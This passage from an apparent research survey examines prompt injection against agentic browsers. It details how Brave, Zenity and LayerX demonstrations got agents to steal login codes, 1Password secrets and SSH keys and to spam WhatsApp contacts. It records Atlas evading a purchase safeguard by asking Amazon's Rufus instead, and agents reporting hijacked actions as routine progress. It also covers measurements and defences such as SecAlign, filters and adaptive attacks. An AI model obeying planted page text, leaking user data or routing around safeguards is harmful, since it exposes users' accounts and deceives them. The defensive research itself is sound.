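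Atlas, Gemini and Comet all combined information from earlier chats across tabs at least some of the time. Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not carry out the bank attack, and the agents sometimes could not reliably recall which page their information came from. A July 2026 preprint co-written by Roesner makes the risk more credible. According to a summary by the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab, the preprint found that attackers could plant text in agents' memory files to attack both current and future sessions. How well this worked depended on the system, the model and the attacker's aim.

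#### How the vendors responded

The researchers gave all the vendors more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent responses that the researchers called thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include an end-to-end prompt injection attack. Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied when the paper appeared, and the University of Washington later reported that Perplexity had declined it too. Gifts from Microsoft, which makes one of the seven products, helped fund the study.

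OpenAI's objection is a fair criticism of the demonstration, since real attackers cannot count on a simplified injection working, but it is a weaker reason to dismiss the finding. In an ordinary browser, the same-origin policy protects the inbox from a malicious page whatever the page contains. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that when an agent is logged in as the user, this protection is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

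They recommend that people avoid agentic browsers for now. On their project page, they instead advise caution, warn particularly about Claude for Chrome because it can run JavaScript, and rate Brave, Edge and Firefox as more secure but less capable. These ratings describe the versions available in early 2026. Gemini's agent could not type until Google added auto browse during the tests.

### How often agents carry data between sites

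Roesner and Kohlbrenner recorded whether something could happen. Wang and colleagues measured how often it did, using their test set SOPBench, published in June 2026. SOPBench has 50 combinations of ten kinds of source page and five kinds of destination, called sinks. The source pages contain private data and include banking, email, airline and pharmacy pages. The sinks are X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms.

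In each attack, the user first asks the agent to do something harmless with private data on the source page. The user then sends the agent to the sink with another harmless task, such as replying to a comment. The attacker has placed a request there for the data the agent has just handled. Wang and colleagues count a violation only if the agent writes exactly the requested data into the sink. They don't count cases where the agent leaks only half of a booking or paraphrases it, so their figures may understate how much private data gets out.

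The tests covered five agentic browsers: the open-source VisualWebArena, SeeAct and BrowserOS, and the commercial Comet and Atlas. Each combination was run 100 times with every model on the open-source systems, but only three times on the commercial ones, which had to be operated by hand.

The results varied greatly with the destination. The table shows the results for airline data, with GPT-5.4 in BrowserOS and GPT-5.5 in Atlas. To produce the optimized injections, one model wrote candidate texts, another scored them after a full browsing run, and the first revised the best ones.

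| Destination | BrowserOS, handwritten injection | BrowserOS, optimized injection | ChatGPT Atlas, handwritten injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 11% | 43% | 1 of 3 |
| Discord | 31% | 70% | 2 of 3 |
| X | 55% | 68% | 2 of 3 |
| GitHub | 72% | 73% | 0 of 3 |
| Google Forms | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |

The rate for Google Forms was also high for data other than airline data. With the handwritten injections and GPT-5.4 in BrowserOS, it was 100% for nine of the ten sources and 81% for the other. One likely reason is that the attacker controls the whole form but can only post a comment on Reddit. The agent is also there to fill in fields, so a question about a booking number may look like part of the task. Wu and colleagues similarly found that agents entered card numbers simply because a form had a field for them.

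Optimizing the injection almost quadrupled the rate on Reddit, so the 11% in the first column is a poor measure of safety against a determined attacker. The rate also varied by model. With handwritten injections and the same airline data, OpenAI's o3 leaked to Reddit in 34% of runs and GPT-5.4-mini in 47%, even though the BrowserOS system prompt includes a warning about prompt injection.

Atlas, a commercial product, leaked the requested data in 99 of its 150 runs (66%), so the failures were not confined to research software. Each of the 50 combinations had only three runs, too few to reveal much about any one of them. The total also gives every combination equal weight, although real users would not encounter them equally often.

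SOPBench is also limited because most of its pages are imitations of familiar sites, generated by GPT-5.4. To check whether this affected the results, Wang and colleagues also tested BrowserOS on saved copies of real pages. With GPT-5.4 and airline data, the violation rates were 40% for X, 63% for GitHub and 98% for Google Forms. These rates were somewhat lower than on the synthetic pages but followed a similar pattern.

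A more important limit of SOPBench is that the private data is already in the agent's history when the attack begins, because the user has just asked the agent to work with it. The attacker doesn't have to make the agent open another account and find it. SOPBench therefore measures how easily an agent hands over what it has recently read. The rates might be much lower if the agent had to fetch a mailbox the user never mentioned, because that would take several unexpected steps.

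### Leaks without an attacker

Wang and colleagues also ran tests with no injected text. They put a source page containing private data inside a frame on the sink page. The user then gave the agent a task, such as summarizing the whole page and writing the summary in a text box. The agent copied private data from the frame into the sink every time, across three sources, three sinks and three models, all in BrowserOS.

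No violations were observed when the agent visited the source and the sink as separate pages with no injected text, so it did not accidentally carry private data from one site to the other. In the frame tests, by contrast, the agent had access to both sites at once and a request that covered everything on the page.

It is debatable whether this counts as a failure of the agent, since the user asked for a summary of the whole page. A person copying the text by hand might notice that a box contains their insurance details and leave it out. But few people know which parts of a page come from another site, and a user who asks for a summary has not necessarily agreed to give one site's data to another. The 100% rate partly reflects the wording of the request, so it cannot be used to estimate how often such leaks would happen in normal use.

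Still, the result shows that better training against injections addresses only part of the problem. The only instruction in this test came from the user, so a model that ignored every injected instruction could still leak the frame's contents. Firefox AI Mode would not leak them, because it never gave them to its model.

Trail of Bits recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents, and Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard, which asks the user before the agent writes one site's data to another. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that restoring the policy is neither sufficient nor necessary for protecting users. It is not sufficient because an agent can leak private data without leaving a site, for example by posting account details in a public comment there. The Instagram attack could also stay within one site if the agent sent the stolen messages through Instagram's own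 chat.

Many useful tasks have to move data between sites, such as ordering ingredients for a soup or comparing laptops from several shops in a note-taking application. Zverev and colleagues criticize SOPBench for testing only leaks between origins and including no harmless tasks that require such transfers. A system that blocked every transfer could get a perfect security score on it while being unable to do these tasks.

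Their criticism of what the policy can achieve is convincing, but it doesn't undermine the measurements. Crossing an origin is an imperfect sign of harm, but it still matters that an agent sends airline bookings to a stranger's form when nobody asked it to. The scheme, host and port that make up an origin don't show whether the user wanted particular data to go there.

### The same injection in three settings

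Another comment on the soup page might tell the model to collect the reader's latest emails and post them in a reply. The following cases all assume that the model obeys. This is pessimistic, since models often refuse and products may ask for confirmation, but it makes the effect of the login easier to see.

In the first case, the user pastes the recipe and comments into a chatbot without tools, memory or access to mail. The model may write that it is looking for the emails, but it cannot open a mailbox and has only the conversation to work with. It might ask the user to paste the emails, which it cannot get any other way, or hide part of the conversation in a link or image, as in the attacks on chat assistants.

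In the second case, an agent reads the page in a separate browser with no saved logins. When it goes to the mail provider, it finds a login page, so it still can't read the emails. But it can already send information on its own. If the user included a name and delivery address in the request for ingredients, the agent could put these in a web address or a public form.

In the third case, the agent uses the browser where the user reads mail. It opens the inbox, reads the messages, returns to the soup page and posts them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar chain that begins with a request to summarize invoices. The service that receives the final request can verify whose credentials came with it but cannot tell that text in an email caused it.

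Trail of Bits carried out a smaller attack with the same steps on real agentic browsers, stealing a name from a logged-in service.

| | Chatbot with pasted text | Logged-out agent | Logged-in agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | The conversation | The conversation and public pages | Also mail, files and account pages wherever the user is logged in |
| Send | Text in its answer, or data in a link or image | Also data in web addresses, public forms and anonymous comments | Also emails, messages and posts in the user's name |
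| Change | Only its answer | Public content that anyone may edit | Also orders, account settings, stored data and other companies' access |
| Undo | The user can disregard the answer, but not recall data already sent | It may be able to reverse an edit, but not recall data | It can cancel some orders and revoke access, but not recall data or unsend most emails |

An agent logged in as the user differs most from one that isn't in the changes it can make. An agent that isn't logged in anywhere can still leak data, but Zverev and colleagues note that after a login, attacks can also cause consequential actions under the user's account. It may be hard for the harness to predict which actions these are, because the same click command can follow a link on one page and delete an account on another.

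A mailbox can also give an attacker access to other accounts, because websites often send login codes and password-reset links by email. If the agent sends the attacker a login code that still works, the attacker may be able to log in to another account without using the agent again.

Undoing the damage requires someone to notice it first. In one of Hossen's tests, GPT-5.5 reported that it had approved access, but described the approval as clearing an obstacle to the billing export. A user who skimmed the summary might take this as good news. The new access would remain after the agent finished, even if the user closed the browser or logged out.

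## Attacks demonstrated on real browsers and injections found on the open web

Hossen ran his consent-screen attacks on a test site that made them easy. Other researchers have attacked browser agents on real services, including Gmail, 1Password, GitHub, Amazon and WhatsApp. Most of these researchers work for companies that sell security products or a competing browser, so they benefit from alarming results. However, their reports are the most detailed accounts of what an injection can do once it reaches a logged-in agent.

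### Stolen codes, passwords and keys

In August 2025, the browser maker Brave published an attack on Perplexity's browser, Comet. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe a user who opens a Reddit post and clicks Comet's button for summarizing the page. An attacker has left a comment there with its text hidden behind a spoiler tag. The tag covers the text until a reader clicks on it, but Comet reads the text without a click.

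The comment first sent Comet to the user's Perplexity account page, where it read the user's email address. Comet then had to request a login code, but the user was already logged in to Perplexity. The researchers got around this with a variant spelling of Perplexity's web address, which the browser treated as a different site where the user wasn't logged in. Comet entered the email address there, and Perplexity emailed a one-time code. The user was also logged in to Gmail, so Comet opened the inbox, read the code and posted it with the email address in a reply to the comment. The attacker could then log in to the user's Perplexity account.

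After the user clicked the button, the attack ran without interruption or further input. Brave reported the flaw on 25 July. Perplexity produced a first fix within two days, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. A test on 13 August suggested that the attack no longer worked, but after publishing the details a week later, Brave found that Perplexity still hadn't fully solved the problem. According to the news site Particle News, Perplexity said it had fixed the flaw and knew of no stolen data. In October, Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) reported that Comet was also vulnerable to injection through screenshots, and that another browser, Fellou, was vulnerable when it navigated to a website.

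A password manager is an even more valuable target than an inbox. In September 2025, Perplexity and 1Password announced a partnership that brought 1Password's browser extension into Comet. *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack on this combination by Zenity Labs, the research group of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. The attacker sends a calendar invitation with ordinary meeting details at the top and instructions far below them, where few people would look. The user then asks Comet to deal with the invitation.

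To open a 1Password vault on a new device, a person needs both the account password and a long code called the Secret Key. Comet needed neither, because an unlocked 1Password extension automatically signs the user in to 1Password's website. In the configuration the researchers tested, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default. Comet opened the vault, found a saved login, revealed the password, and sent both the username and password to the attacker's server as part of a web address. It then returned to the calendar and reported that it had finished. Zenity calls this a zero-click attack, but as with EchoLeak, it can begin only after the user asks for something.

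1Password concluded in November 2025 that its product had no vulnerability, since the attack left its encryption and login system intact. This position is defensible because each program did what its makers had designed it to do, as in Hardy's story of the compiler. 1Password still published a warning in January 2026 and added settings that turn off automatic sign-in and make the extension ask before it fills in a password. Perplexity acknowledged the flaw, and in February it improved its detection of injections, made the agent ask for confirmation more often and let users bar the agent from chosen sites. Zenity Labs considers barring sites the strongest of Perplexity's measures, because barring Comet from 1Password's site would have prevented the entire attack. Users have to set up both this restriction and 1Password's new settings themselves.

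LayerX, a browser security company, used the same attack on six products: ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. It named the attack BioShocking, after a video game whose hero accepts a false reality. In the demonstration, the user asks the agent to solve a puzzle on a web page. The puzzle rewards wrong answers to simple sums, then tells the agent to open another page and copy the contents of a text box. That page redirects to a GitHub repository belonging to the user's employer, where the user is logged in.

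LayerX had planted SSH credentials, which are used to log in to remote computers, in a plain text file in the repository. All six agents copied the credentials to the attacker's page, and none identified the request as a breach of its rules.

LayerX says the wrong answers convince the agent it is in a fictional world, where its safety rules don't apply. The demonstration doesn't establish this, because LayerX reports no comparison with a puzzle that rewards correct answers. The agents may have treated the copying as one more step in the game the user had asked them to win, much as Wang and colleagues' agents filled in whatever a form asked for. LayerX also doesn't say how many attempts it needed.

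A browser agent that refuses one injection may still follow another. Comet and Claude for Chrome did not follow instructions on a page in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's mild test, but LayerX got both to hand over credentials. LayerX reported the attack to Anthropic in January 2026, around the time of the university's tests.

LayerX said that OpenAI fixed the flaw, Perplexity closed the report without acting on it, Anthropic's patch failed, and the makers of the other three browsers did not respond. Mascellino (2026) reported this in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* on 24 June, having asked the vendors for comment.

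### Orders and account changes

Zenity Labs extended its attack on 1Password to take over the whole vault rather than a single password. Using the same kind of invitation, the researchers made Comet open the account settings and start a password change. The extension filled in the current password, and Comet entered a new one that the attacker had chosen. After a password change, 1Password offers the user an "Emergency Kit" that contains the Secret Key. Comet read the key and the account's email address and sent both to the attacker, who then had everything needed to log in from another computer.

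A second login factor, such as a code from a phone, would have kept the attacker out at that point. A company that manages its employees' logins centrally would also have been safe from the takeover, since an employee couldn't have changed the password without an administrator's approval. Neither measure would have stopped Comet from sending out individual passwords, because the vault was already open.

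In August 2026, Zenity presented about 20 flaws in browsers and extensions from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. CTech reported that in one demonstration, a malicious email got Claude in Chrome to extract data from Gmail, share the user's Google Drive with the attacker and compromise the user's Slack and Claude accounts. Sharing a Drive is a small settings change, but it lets the attacker come back for the files without using the agent again.

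Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam* reports another demonstration, in which Zenity had Atlas choose a tablet for a user signed in to Amazon, add it to the basket and enter a new delivery address. According to SecurityWeek, the address was the attacker's. OpenAI's safeguards then stopped Atlas from completing the purchase.

Amazon's website has an AI shopping assistant called Rufus. The researchers had Atlas ask Rufus to place the order, and Rufus did. NDTV's *OpenAI Browser Flaw Could Let Hackers Spam Your WhatsApp Contacts* points out that Rufus itself had not been injected. It received an ordinary request that appeared to come from the customer.

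The safeguard kept Atlas from making the purchase itself. But Atlas evidently treated sending a chat message to Rufus as less risky than clicking the purchase button, although both had the same result. Rufus could not have caught the attack by looking for injected text, because Atlas's request contained nothing suspicious. As more websites add assistants that can act for customers, rules about what a browser agent may click will cover a smaller share of the ways it can act.

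### Instructions stored for later

Most of these attacks end when the agent finishes its task, although their effects may last. In October 2025, days after Atlas came out, LayerX described a way to plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, where they could affect every later conversation.

The user only has to click a link to a malicious page while logged in to ChatGPT. The page then uses cross-site request forgery to write the attacker's instructions directly into ChatGPT's memory. SpAIware had the same result, but it required ChatGPT to read the attacker's page and follow the instructions on it.

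In LayerX's example, a user later asks ChatGPT to write a program. The planted instructions make ChatGPT add a line that fetches more code from the attacker's server and tries to run it with extra privileges. ChatGPT sometimes gave a mild warning about the result, and LayerX acknowledges that ChatGPT may block other attempts. LayerX says the attack can "execute remote code", but in this example the attacker's code runs only if the user runs the program.

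The planted text is tied to the ChatGPT account, so it carries over to other computers and browsers. It stays until the user finds it in the settings and deletes it, according to The Hacker News' *New ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2025). The flaw was therefore not specific to Atlas, but LayerX considered Atlas users more exposed because Atlas logs them in to ChatGPT by default and stopped only 5.8% of 103 real malicious pages, compared with 47% for Chrome and 53% for Edge. LayerX reported the flaw to OpenAI and withheld the technical details, which protected users but made its claim hard for outsiders to check.

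### Messages to every contact

Zenity's best-known demonstration at Black Hat began with a request to sign up for a newsletter. The user gave Atlas a link posted on X, and the linked page contained hidden instructions in Hebrew. According to Gulf News, the researchers avoided English because Atlas's filters were built to catch attacks in that language. The page also falsely claimed that nothing real was at stake, a tactic similar to LayerX's game. Atlas opened the user's logged-in WhatsApp account in the browser and sent the same message to every contact.

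The attack sent WhatsApp messages from the user's real account, so recipients had more reason to trust them than ordinary spam. It did this without breaking WhatsApp's encryption or exploiting a flaw in WhatsApp. Each message asked its recipient to sign up for the newsletter too, and recipients who gave that task to a vulnerable agent could pass the attack on to their own contacts.

How far it would spread depends on how many recipients do that. Suppose a victim has *n* contacts, a share *d* of them hand the link to a vulnerable agent that is logged in to WhatsApp, and the attack succeeds with probability *s*. Each victim then leads to an average of

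*n* × *d* × *s*

new victims, and the attack keeps growing only if this number is above one. With 200 contacts and a success rate of 50%, one contact in every hundred would have to use such an agent for the sign-up. That seems a lot at present, since Gulf News describes the adoption of these browsers as modest. Most recipients would just get a phishing message from a friend. Zenity showed the first step of the spread, which is harmful enough without the rest.

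Zenity reported its findings on Atlas to OpenAI in January 2026. The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts* reports that a spokesperson said OpenAI had deployed an update "earlier this year" and carried its protections over to the new ChatGPT app. Atlas shut down four days after the talk. SecurityWeek was less optimistic about a fix, because the attack relies on the product's core function of reading web pages and acting on them across accounts. An update could well have stopped this particular attack without solving that broader problem. The researchers told reporters that Atlas, despite its prominence in the headlines, had the most protections of all the products they tested.

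### Attacks by browser extensions

A malicious browser extension can also hijack an agent. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, September 2026) describes an attack that affects the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude in Chrome. The user must have installed the extension, which is much harder for an attacker to achieve than getting an agent to read a comment.

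In July 2026, the company Manifold Security found a similar flaw in Claude for Chrome, which has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks on them. The extension did not check whether a click was real, so any other extension could fake one and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. This is why such attacks only partly count as prompt injection. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, and as critical if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking.

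Claude was a confused deputy here too, but the attacker only faked a click, and the instructions Claude followed were Anthropic's own. Training Claude to better distinguish instructions from data would therefore not have helped, though an ordinary check that the click was real might have. The newsletter aicentral describes a related flaw, which LayerX disclosed in May 2026 as ClaudeBleed. The Claude extension trusted every script running on the claude.ai site without checking that it came from Anthropic.

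### How far to trust the demonstrations

Brave competes with Comet, and LayerX and Zenity sell protection against attacks of this kind. Zenity (2026) reviewed its Black Hat findings and announced a $125 million investment in the same post. These companies choose which attacks to publish and have little reason to mention failed ones. None of the reports on Comet, 1Password, BioShocking or ChatGPT's memory gives a success rate, so they show only that an attack worked at least once on the version tested. Press coverage mostly repeats the finders' accounts and adds little independent evidence.

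The vendors' reactions are better evidence. OpenAI said it updated Atlas to address Zenity's findings, and Perplexity and 1Password both changed their products after the vault attack. Vendors that objected mostly disputed whose fault the problem was, how serious it was or whether it was already fixed. For example, according to aicentral, Perplexity at first saw no security impact in CometJacking, an earlier LayerX attack that hid a prompt in a link. No vendor quoted above claims that a demonstration was faked or didn't work. The University of Washington's attack on Atlas, by researchers who don't sell a rival product, also makes the companies' claims about cross-site theft more credible.

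### Injections on the open web

Demonstrations can't show how many websites try to inject prompts into visiting agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched for injections in about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts.

The researchers collected typical injection phrases from studies, industry reports and published attacks, then varied the wording to produce a list of 3,963. A search for these phrases gave 27,860 matches. Many were harmless, because articles about prompt injection often quote the same phrases. Two reviewers sorted the matches, labelling similar ones as a group and checking the remaining unclear ones individually. They found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in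 87,000.

To learn more about the aims of injections, they added 3,312 examples from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan computers connected to the internet. The table shows the aims they identified in the combined set of 15,387. An injection can have more than one aim, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
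| Stop AI systems from reusing content or personal information | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the model's task for an unclear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract a system prompt or other secrets | 13 | 10 |

Most of this text seems to target programs that collect web pages in bulk. The most common injection is a request for a series of random numbers. Other site owners tell AI systems not to train on their content, or add an instruction to a sign-up form to detect bots. These are still prompt injections, because a site owner has no authority over a visitor's model, but the owner is often defending the site and doesn't want anything from the user. Promotional injections are closer to what Microsoft found behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. They include 48 that promote a job candidate to an AI system screening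 applications.

Attempts to steal information were very rare. Of the 13 found, nine asked for a system prompt and four for other secrets. Khodayari and colleagues derived their categories from the injections they found, and none covers reading a user's mail or ordering goods from a user's account, so such attacks were probably absent from their set or very uncommon in it.

Site operators were responsible for 80.6% of the injections in Common Crawl. Another 17.6% were in content that one party writes and another hosts, such as job advertisements. The remaining 1.8%, or 220 injections on 81 hosts, were in comments and other contributions from ordinary visitors, the route that Brave used against Comet.

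A browser agent would never see many of these injections, because about half of the combined set was in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends ahead of the page itself. Browsers don't display headers, and the usual inputs for a browser agent (page source, accessibility tree or screenshot) don't include them. About 87% of all the injections were invisible to people. Injections also tend to last. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained one at that time.

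#### How often models obeyed them

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 different injections from their collection on 13 models. Each model had to summarize the page in four formats, which gave 5,200 runs.

| Format of the page | Model obeyed the injection | Model failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Outline of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML source | 1.1% | 20.3% |
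| Full server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Plain text was the riskiest format, probably because it removes the signs that an instruction was hidden. HTML source shows when a sentence is inside a comment or has been made invisible, while in plain text it looks like any other part of the page. The two longest formats had low rates partly because some pages were too long for some models to process, so those rates are not evidence of resistance.

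Small open models followed injected instructions 8.0% of the time on plain text. In 800 runs across all formats, the commercial models followed the injection 5 times and pointed it out about a quarter of the time. In six runs across all the models, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway. Dong and colleagues saw similar behavior in agents.

These rates are much lower than those in the demonstrations, but the injections were also much cruder. Ninety-nine percent of them directly ordered the model to drop its task, and most were not tailored to a particular product. The test also ended with the summary, and no model had tools or a logged-in account, so the results are little evidence of what an agent would have done next.

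#### What the search could miss

The researchers acknowledge that their count is a minimum. They searched ordinary text for known English phrases, so they would have missed Zenity's Hebrew instructions, an altered picture like WebMirage's and the polite comment on the soup page. Common Crawl also contains few pages that require a login, and a malicious site can hide an injection from visitors that don't look like AI agents. The method is therefore least likely to find the attacks that matter most to a browser agent's user.

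Khodayari and colleagues summarize related findings from security teams at two large companies. Google also searched Common Crawl and reported 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. In March 2026, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, reported disguised and dynamically generated injections in its internet traffic data. Neither team estimated how common injections are on the public web, so the 32% can't be converted into a number of dangerous pages. One three-month interval is also too little to establish a trend, though the same growth every three months would triple the number in a year.

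### Losses by real users

Researchers staged all the browser attacks above, so none was a real loss, and Khodayari and colleagues counted injections, not victims. Lists of AI incidents can present such demonstrations as actual harm. OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, describes Zenity's WhatsApp messages as direct harm to users while also calling the attack a proof of concept. A count of losses based on such entries would therefore include conference demonstrations.

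Criminals are interested in AI agents. Zenity (2026) reported an active campaign to steal credentials through "skills", add-ons that give an agent new instructions or abilities. But users choose to add skills, so the campaign is more like the malicious extensions than an injection in a web page.

This evidence includes no confirmed loss to someone whose browser agent obeyed a web page, but that is weak evidence that no such loss has occurred. In the 1Password attack, Comet told the user that it had dealt with the meeting, and the theft looked like normal browsing. A real victim might only discover weeks later that a stranger had used one of their accounts, and would have little reason to suspect a calendar invitation.

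## Training and filters against injection, and how often attacks still succeed

Atlas and Claude in Chrome both had defences against prompt injection when Zenity attacked them. Some of these defences come from training the model to ignore commands in web pages. Others are filters, usually smaller models that check a page for injections before the agent acts on it. Developers need example attacks to train both the model and the filters, and they now use other models to write many of these attacks.

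### Training a model to ignore embedded commands

In 2024, Chen, Piet and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley tried to separate instructions from data in language models, much as a parameterized query does in a database. Their method, *StruQ*, puts the developer's instructions after one reserved marker and the data after another. Software deletes any copies of the markers from the data, so an attacker can't use one to end the data and start a fake instruction. The researchers then fine-tuned existing models, training them further on examples in this format. Some examples had a stray command in the data, which the models were trained to ignore.

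The resulting models ignored nearly all handwritten injections, but an automated search could still often find strings of tokens that worked. *SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) improved on this by also showing the model what not to do. Each training input *x* contains an injection and comes with two answers. The good answer, *y*⁺, does only what the user asked, and the bad answer, *y*⁻, obeys the injection. Training minimizes

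−log σ( β log [π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)] − β log [π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*)] ).

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before the training, σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how closely π must stay to π₀. The value falls as the model makes the good answer more likely and the bad one less likely, compared with the frozen copy. StruQ's training directly does only the first, making the good answer more likely. With SecAlign, attack success rates fell below 10%, even for attacks much more sophisticated than those in the training examples. In 2025, some of the same researchers applied a version of the method to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and published the weights as Meta SecAlign.

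Many of the injections in the early tests just told the model to print a certain word. That command is unrelated to the user's task, so it is easier to recognize than a comment offering a browser agent a newer recipe.

Commercial developers now train their models on simulated web pages. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it uses reinforcement learning, rewarding Claude when it identifies an injection in a page and declines to follow it, even if the text sounds official or urgent. The company has since built a library of attacks from its own automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. When a new attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library and uses it to train later models and filters.

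### Filters that screen pages

A filter can be added to an agent without retraining its model. Perplexity published one in December 2025, together with a test set. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes 14,719 sample HTML pages, some with an injection and some without. The injections vary in aim, wording and place on the page. Many pages also contain harmless text that looks a little like a command, so a filter can't score well by flagging every imperative sentence.

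The researchers fine-tuned an open Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to classify the pages. It detected about 84% of the attacks, and about 98% of the pages it flagged really contained one. Combining the two figures gives an F1 score, a standard measure of a classifier's accuracy, of

2 × 0.98 × 0.84 ÷ (0.98 + 0.84) ≈ 0.90.

Injections in HTML comments were easier to detect than those in visible text. This is a problem for browser agents, because the text a stranger can add to someone else's site is usually visible.

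The 98% would be far lower on the open web. If hostile and harmless pages are about equally common in the test set, the filter wrongly flagged about 2% of the harmless ones. Khodayari and colleagues found an injection on about one page in 124,000. At these rates, a million pages would contain about eight injections, and the filter would catch about seven of them and raise some 20,000 false alarms. The real number of false alarms would probably be smaller, since few ordinary pages contain text that resembles a command. But a browser that blocked every flagged page could still block far more harmless pages than hostile ones.

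When one of Anthropic's filters for Claude in Chrome detects a likely injection in a page or email, the system warns Claude to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, to check with the user. A separate classifier checks each action Claude is about to take against the user's request and blocks any that don't match.

If a filter misses 16% of attacks and the trained model behind it obeys 8%, multiplying the two rates suggests that about 1.3% of attacks will succeed. This calculation assumes that attacks that get past the filter are no more likely than others to work on the model. A polite, plausible injection may well do both, as EchoLeak did, so the actual rate could be higher.

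### Attackers trained by the defender

A library of known attacks goes out of date, so OpenAI trained a model to invent new ones against its Atlas browser, as *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes. The attacker model writes a candidate injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent as if the agent had come across the text. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, which the attacker uses to revise the injection. The attacker can repeat this several times before it commits to a final version. OpenAI then rewards it according to whether the attack worked.

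The record of the agent's reasoning is much more useful to the attacker than a pass or fail, because it shows where the agent flagged the injected instructions as suspicious or stopped following them. OpenAI doesn't show users the agent's full reasoning, so it hopes its automated attacker has an advantage over outsiders. It trained the attacker with reinforcement learning partly because a harmful task, such as a bank transfer, may take many steps before anyone can tell whether the attack succeeded. Earlier automated attackers mostly got a model to output a certain phrase or make one wrong tool call. According to OpenAI, its attacker could guide the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and found strategies that neither its human testers nor outside reports had described.

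In one example, the attacker put an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working on this task, the agent read the email and sent the resignation letter, but never wrote the out-of-office reply.

When the attacker finds a new kind of attack, OpenAI trains the agent's model against it and looks for weaknesses in the surrounding system, such as its monitoring. When OpenAI described this process in December 2025, it had already given all Atlas users a new model from one round of it. The company also planned to copy real attackers' techniques and use them in the same process.

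OpenAI gave no attack success rates from before or after the update. Its account is good evidence that the attacker found serious flaws, but it doesn't show how many remained. Zenity reported its own findings on Atlas the following month, so outsiders could still find attacks despite OpenAI's advantage.

### Whether safety learned in chat carries over

Long before browser agents, developers trained chat models to refuse harmful requests. In *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken as Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024) partly tested whether this training also protects agents. They wrote BrowserART, a test set of 100 harmful tasks that a person might give a browser agent, and gave the same tasks to models in a chat and in a browser.

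Models that refused a request in chat often attempted it as agents. When people reworded the requests to get around refusals, an agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of the 100 tasks, and one built on OpenAI's o1-preview attempted 63. Training had evidently made the models better at avoiding harmful answers than harmful actions. These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current products.

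Also, BrowserART doesn't measure resistance to indirect injection, because its harmful instructions come from the user, not a third party. A model could be good at refusing harmful requests from users but bad at ignoring instructions injected by third parties, as *Harness Matters* found with Claude Opus 4.5.

Anthropic's newer models provide more evidence that the two abilities are separate. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 was better than Opus 4.7 at refusing malicious requests but somewhat less robust against prompt injection. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test. In agentic coding and computer-use tests without extra safeguards, however, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. It also helped most often with legitimate security work, so some of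 the change may reflect a general willingness to help with security tasks.

A developer therefore has to test injection directly and can't rely on a model's good record of refusing harmful users or its good record in chat.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Even direct tests can mislead if the attacks in them never change. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including StruQ and Meta SecAlign, with adaptive attacks that used several kinds of automated search as well as human testers. Most of the original studies had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

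The original results may still be correct, since they measured how well a defence dealt with attacks that existed before it did. Nasr and colleagues used a great deal of computing power and, in some cases, detailed access to the target. An ordinary criminal may have neither, so the 90% rate doesn't predict how often everyday attacks succeed, and neither does a near-zero rate on a fixed test set.

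None of these 12 defences was a complete browser product. Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026), in *MUZZLE*, brought adaptive attacks to agents that operate websites. MUZZLE is a program in which several language models work together to find injections, with hardly any human help. A person specifies the agent, a harmless task and what the attacker wants. The program then works as follows:

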